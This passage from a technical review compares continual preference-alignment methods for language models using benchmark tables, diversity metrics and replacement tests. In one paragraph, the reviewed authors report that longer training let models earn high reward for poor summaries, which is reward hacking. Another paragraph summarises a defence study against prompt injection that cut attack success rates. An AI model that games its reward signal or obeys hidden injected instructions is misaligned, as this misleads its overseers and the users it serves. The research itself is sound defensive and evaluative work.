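| IPO with replay | 0.814 | 0.741 | 0.654 | 0.736 | −0.028 | 0.755 |
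| Supervised, L2 | 0.780 | 0.764 | 0.640 | 0.728 | −0.024 | 0.744 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.725 | −0.011 | 0.732 |
| CoH with replay | 0.807 | 0.743 | 0.625 | 0.725 | −0.027 | 0.743 |
| Supervised, unprotected | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.708 | −0.043 | 0.736 |

(The paper gives 0.720 as the average for unprotected training, which doesn't match its three task scores.)

COPR came within 0.008 of iterated RLHF without retraining on all the old data. Iterated RLHF's task scores have uncertainties of 0.04 to 0.07, so the experiment can't show which is better.

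COPR scored 0.020 higher than DPO with replay, a lead of about twice the combined uncertainty. Surprisingly, 0.017 of that lead was already present just after training on each task, and less forgetting accounts for only the remaining 0.003.

EWC and RRHF forgot less than COPR, and DER++ forgot about as much, but all three had learned less to begin with. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RRHF avoids overfitting the replayed pairs because its loss stops changing the model once the ranking is right. They add that this, together with the lack of a reference model, keeps RRHF from learning stronger preferences.

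In Zhang and colleagues' table, supervised training with DER++ scored higher than the alignment methods CPPO, IPO, RRHF and CoH. This contradicts their statement that all the alignment methods beat the supervised ones.

The comparison also varies the training loss and the protection against forgetting at the same time. EWC appears only with supervised training and plain replay only with preference losses, so the table can't show whether EWC would have protected DPO as well as replay did. That matters to a developer who has to delete old examples, because EWC needs only the importance weights calculated before the deletion. Among the supervised runs, EWC raised the final average by 0.028 over unprotected training and DER++ by 0.035, so EWC achieved most of DER++'s gain without storing any examples.

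### The earlier comparison with 1% replay

The March 2024 version covers more of the older methods but leaves out iterated RLHF. Every baseline replayed 1% of the old data. PRO, which appears only in this version, trains the model to prefer the top-ranked response over all the others, then the next one over those below it.

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer | Average just after learning |
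|---|---|---|---|
| COPR, linear scores | 0.863 | +0.006 | 0.859 |
| COPR, Gaussian scores | 0.855 | −0.021 | 0.869 |
| DPO | 0.848 | −0.026 | 0.865 |
| RRHF | 0.845 | −0.020 | 0.858 |
| PRO | 0.842 | −0.038 | 0.867 |
| CoH | 0.838 | −0.027 | 0.856 |
| Supervised, DER++ | 0.831 | −0.017 | 0.842 |
| Supervised, LwF | 0.829 | −0.024 | 0.845 |
| Supervised, TFCL | 0.825 | −0.021 | 0.839 |
| Supervised, A-GEM | 0.824 | −0.022 | 0.839 |
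| Supervised, EWC | 0.817 | −0.026 | 0.834 |
| Supervised, MAS | 0.813 | −0.027 | 0.831 |
| Supervised, L2 | 0.807 | −0.028 | 0.826 |

These scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones. DPO's score for questions is almost the same in both tables (0.825 and 0.828), but its score for film reviews is 0.844 here, despite a smaller replay share, and 0.672 in the 2025 table. The scoring of reviews and summaries probably changed between versions.

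COPR ranks first in both, but for opposite reasons. Here the linear version learned slightly less than DPO but ranked first because it did not forget. EWC also went from one of the more forgetful methods to one of the least. The final averages are therefore more consistent evidence than the forgetting figures, which depend on small changes in two old tasks.

### Three groups of domains

For their domain tests, both teams used the same 18 Stanford domains in the same three groups, again with Llama-7B. The results for ordinary PPO come from Zhang, Lei and colleagues, and the others from the 2025 COPR paper.

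| Method | Final average | Uncertainty | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO | 0.890 | 0.042 | −0.013 |
| Iterated RLHF | 0.879 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| COPR | 0.877 | 0.010 | −0.001 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.874 | 0.043 | −0.017 |
| DPO with replay | 0.858 | 0.022 | −0.021 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.849 | 0.015 | −0.037 |
| IPO with replay | 0.849 | 0.010 | −0.027 |
| Supervised, all domains together | 0.845 | 0.015 | −0.006 |
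| CoH with replay | 0.839 | 0.008 | −0.031 |
| Supervised, in order | 0.832 | 0.006 | −0.022 |

The top four methods scored too close together to rank. Ordinary PPO did about as well as COPR, even though COPR used both replay and constraints and PPO has no retention penalty on the policy. Either there was little to forget, or reinforcement learning itself protected the old behaviour, as studies of on-policy training suggest.

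RRHF had the least forgetting on the three tasks but the most here, so a developer shouldn't choose a method based on its retention on one benchmark.

### When retraining on everything loses

Iterated RLHF ranks near the bottom in the CPPO paper, although it is the upper bound in the COPR paper because it trains on all the old and new data there. The table covers the two-stage test on Reddit summaries described earlier, which used GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters). ROUGE measures word overlap with a human-written summary.

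| Method | Judge's score, all posts | Fall on first task | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.21 | −0.16 | 0.179 |
| CPPO, fixed weights | 3.10 | −0.16 | 0.179 |
| HN-PPO | 2.85 | 0.03 | 0.201 |
| PPO with TFCL | 2.84 | 0.05 | 0.178 |
| PPO with LwF | 2.82 | 0.03 | 0.179 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.80 | 0.04 | 0.196 |
| NLPO | 2.80 | 0.01 | 0.181 |
| PPO with MAS | 2.71 | 0.04 | 0.179 |
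| PPO with L2 | 2.70 | 0.06 | 0.196 |
| Iterated RLHF | 2.67 | 0.06 | 0.200 |
| PPO, penalty on reward model only | 2.61 | 0.08 | 0.188 |
| PPO, unprotected | 2.50 | 0.14 | 0.186 |
| Supervised, in order | 1.50 | | 0.237 |

HN-PPO uses a second network to generate the policy's weights for each task. NLPO narrows the choice at each step to the most probable tokens.

Even an L2 penalty scored slightly higher than iterated RLHF, which retrains on all the data, though the difference was smaller than the uncertainty of 0.11 to 0.12. Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute this to PPO being unstable. During their PPO runs, the KL divergence and the errors in predicted reward suddenly jumped, and the reward stopped improving. Iterated RLHF trains on more data but still uses PPO.

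Results on the first task support this explanation. PPO with EWC, like CPPO, already outscored ordinary PPO on that task, by 2.83 to 2.63, when there was no earlier preference task to protect.

By the end, training on all the data had raised unprotected PPO's score by 0.16, while CPPO scored 0.54 higher than iterated RLHF. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered much more than access to old data, at least for two similar summarisation tasks. The experiment doesn't include a fair upper bound, which would retrain on all the data with CPPO's algorithm.

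The COPR paper's test on three tasks switched to Llama-7B, which made PPO steadier, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues found in their own domain experiment. It also used tasks with much less in common. CPPO's reward model has to learn to score answers, summaries and film reviews in turn, without any comparisons from earlier tasks, and the COPR paper gives this as the reason for CPPO's fall to 0.742. Iterated RLHF can train a new reward model on all three. Full retraining is an upper bound only when the optimiser works well, and its advantage is larger when the tasks differ.

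CPPO's lower ROUGE score is weak evidence against it, because a summary can share words with the human-written one and still be poor. Supervised training had the highest ROUGE score and by far the lowest score from the judge.

CPPO may also have trained the model to write in ways that the judge overrates. The judge gave CPPO's summaries 3.21 and human-written ones 2.90, but a model as small as GPT-2 small is unlikely to summarise better than people. Zhang, Lei and colleagues acknowledge this risk. When they trained for 100,000 steps, about four times as long as in the main runs, the reward model's scores rose well above the judge's, and both PPO and CPPO could get high rewards for poor summaries.

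### What people thought of the results

Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained the larger GPT-2 XL with PPO and CPPO and had human raters score summaries of 100 posts.

| Source of summary | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.90 | 1.03 |
| ChatGPT | 4.76 | 1.01 |
| CPPO | 4.73 | 1.23 |
| PPO | 4.37 | 1.18 |

The evidence that CPPO beats PPO is reasonably good (p = 0.037). CPPO's summaries were rated below the human ones here, whereas the judge ranked them the other way round, although the models were different sizes. Zhang, Lei and colleagues call CPPO's performance comparable to ChatGPT's, but the ratings vary so much, and cover only 100 posts, that the data would also fit a true gap of about 0.3 between the two in either direction. They note that CPPO still repeated words and sentences, as small models often do. The ratings measure the quality of the summaries,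 not whether the model retained old preferences.

The human evaluation of COPR is weaker evidence. GPT-4 scored responses from COPR, DPO with replay and RRHF with replay from 1 to 5 for relevance, helpfulness, correctness, coherence and safety, with each pair presented in both orders to offset any position bias. People then adjusted GPT-4's scores, so the human and GPT-4 ratings were likely to agree. Both favour COPR, and DPO does especially badly on coherence, but the paper shows the results only as plots without numbers.

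The printed examples give a reason to be careful with the GPT-4 scores. One prompt is part of a review of John Huston's last film, an adaptation of James Joyce's *The Dead*. COPR's continuation wrongly describes *The Dead* as the director's next film, based on a two-paragraph story about a woman whose son has died. GPT-4 gave this continuation an average of 4.75. In another example, someone asked whether to do anything about the slugs in their garden. DPO's answer was only that the slugs were pretty, and GPT-4 gave it 3.5.

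### Preference collapse and the variety of responses

In preference collapse, a minority's preferences almost disappear from a model's responses. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer and 30% prefer a long one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is $\log(7/3)=0.85$. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy with $\beta=1$ gives the short one 70% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives the short one 99.98% of the time.

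Repeated updates can have the same effect gradually, as in the earlier example of one preference in three batches. With this 70–30 split and $\beta=1$, three updates would raise the short answer's share to 93%. Both COPR and DPO build on the last policy in this way, and DPO's lack of a finite target pushes the share up further.

Zhang and colleagues tested for collapse by measuring the variety of the generated text.

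| Source of text | Distinct-2 | MSTTR | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.686 | 0.693 | 6.53 | 0.102 |
| COPR | 0.661 | 0.704 | 6.32 | 0.097 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.497 | 0.599 | 5.15 | 0.142 |
| DPO with replay | 0.419 | 0.541 | 4.28 | 0.192 |

Distinct-2 is the share of distinct two-word sequences. MSTTR (mean segmental type–token ratio) is the average share of different words in equal-length segments of the text, which makes it less sensitive to text length. Entropy is higher when the text uses many different words with more even frequency. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap with one another, so a lower score means more variety.

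On all four measures, COPR was close to human text and DPO was furthest from it. This is strong evidence that DPO with replay produced more repetitive writing in this experiment, and it is consistent with DPO's low ratings for coherence.

The link to preference collapse is looser. A model could use a rich vocabulary and still give the majority's answer every time. A more direct test would be to sample 100 responses to each prompt on which people's votes were split, then compare each answer's share of the responses with its share of the votes. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report the variety after each task, so the loss could have come from the first round of DPO rather than from repeated updates. The growing probability gap on DPO's replay data, mentioned earlier, is some evidence of a cumulative effect.

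### Tests by other groups

CPPO and COPR come from overlapping teams with the same lead author, who also assembled the benchmarks. The models, GPT-2 (2019) and Llama-7B (2023), are old and had not been through the extensive alignment that a current assistant has, so there was less alignment to damage. With two or three tasks, backward transfer is an average of one or two numbers.

Li and colleagues, a separate group, criticised both papers for using too few tasks. They re-implemented CPPO for LifeAlign's six-task test but did not test COPR. The table gives the DeepSeek judge's scores for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as percentages.

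| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| LifeAlign | 57.42 | +1.31 |
| All six tasks together | 57.01 | |
| A separate model for each task | 54.84 | |
| Plain replay | 49.11 | −6.66 |
| O-LoRA | 48.66 | −18.28 |
| EWC | 46.15 | −11.82 |
| CPPO | 46.05 | −10.20 |
| GEM | 45.15 | −10.47 |
| Sequential training, unprotected | 44.52 | −9.21 |
| L2P | 34.04 | +3.26 |

(The paper's summary table gives unprotected training 39.72, but its scores on the six tasks average 44.52.)

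GEM, by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, is the earlier method that A-GEM simplifies. O-LoRA gives each task its own adapter and pushes the adapters towards orthogonal directions. L2P freezes the model and learns a small pool of prompts to prepend to the input. L2P has the best backward transfer but the worst final score, so it is another method that forgot little because it learned little.

CPPO scored about the same as EWC and only slightly higher than unprotected training. Its average across the judge's score and two measures of word overlap was 25.89, compared with 26.09 for EWC and 32.22 for plain replay. Plain replay also scored higher than CPPO on other models, with 59.42 against 47.05 on Mistral and 57.31 against 47.57 on Llama 3.1.

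This test doesn't settle how good CPPO is, because the re-implementation may differ from the original in important ways. Li and colleagues say that every baseline went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but CPPO's weights are part of PPO training. They also describe the two weights as a clipping parameter and a reward-scaling parameter, which doesn't match the CPPO paper. Replay also had an advantage, since 20% of its training data for each new task came from old examples, while CPPO is designed to use none. Still, the test shows that CPPO's large lead on Reddit summaries shouldn't be expected to carry over to varied tasks.

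Li and colleagues ran EWC with $\lambda=0.1$. In the two-parameter example, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 would let the important parameter move to 2.05 instead of 1.2. Fisher values in large networks are usually tiny, so this setting may have provided almost no protection. A developer testing EWC should try values of $\lambda$ over several orders of magnitude before rejecting the method.

LifeAlign's lead over plain replay also varies a lot by model, from 8.3 points on Qwen to 3.5 on Llama 3.1 and only 0.7 on Mistral. None of the scores have error bars. On Mistral, most developers would probably choose plain replay because it is much simpler.

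Gradient projection has done better in a related problem. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, wanted to train models to be safer without weakening their general abilities. They calculate gradients on small samples of general data, such as reasoning and coding, and find a set of perpendicular directions $U$ that spans them. They then remove those directions from every safety update:

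$$\tilde g=g-U\,U^\top g$$

A-GEM corrects an update only when it would do harm, whereas this rule also removes changes that would have helped. In the earlier example, it would turn both $(1,-2)$ and $(1,2)$ into $(1,0)$. The directions change as the model learns, so the method recalculates them every few steps. With supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the average gain across the safety and ability tests rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment used the rule to protect general abilities, and it is not yet known whether the rule also protects earlier preferences.

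Projection and replay may also work well together. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) studies further pre-training, not preferences, but it combines replay with gradient alignment, an idea related to projection. It uses updates in the style of Reptile, an algorithm that takes several ordinary training steps and then moves the model only part of the way towards the resulting weights. This favours changes that suit several batches at once. The combination improved both retention and new learning, and the gradient alignment added almost no computation.

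The choice of old examples to replay can matter as much as their number. *COPA* (2026) describes continual preference training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. The method replays an old example more often when the model only weakly prefers the good response, with probability proportional to exp(−margin), where the margin is the strength of that preference. Three examples with margins of 0, 1 and 3 would receive 71%, 26% and 4% of the replays.

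Compared with replaying every example equally often, this cut the attackers' success rate from 16.3% to 3.5% and raised average performance from 0.600 to 0.850. Backward transfer was slightly positive either way (+0.003 and +0.028), so that metric would not have shown how badly uniform replay did in the middle of the sequence. DPO overwrote earlier defences faster than replay could restore them. GRPO, which trains on the model's own responses, worked better on the same sequence of attacks.

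Replaying mostly weak examples means rarely replaying the pairs the model is most confident about, and those may be the ones that degrade most. They did when Bhandari and colleagues trained a helpful model on harmlessness. Recalculating the margins during training would help, because a confident pair would be replayed more often once its margin started to fall.
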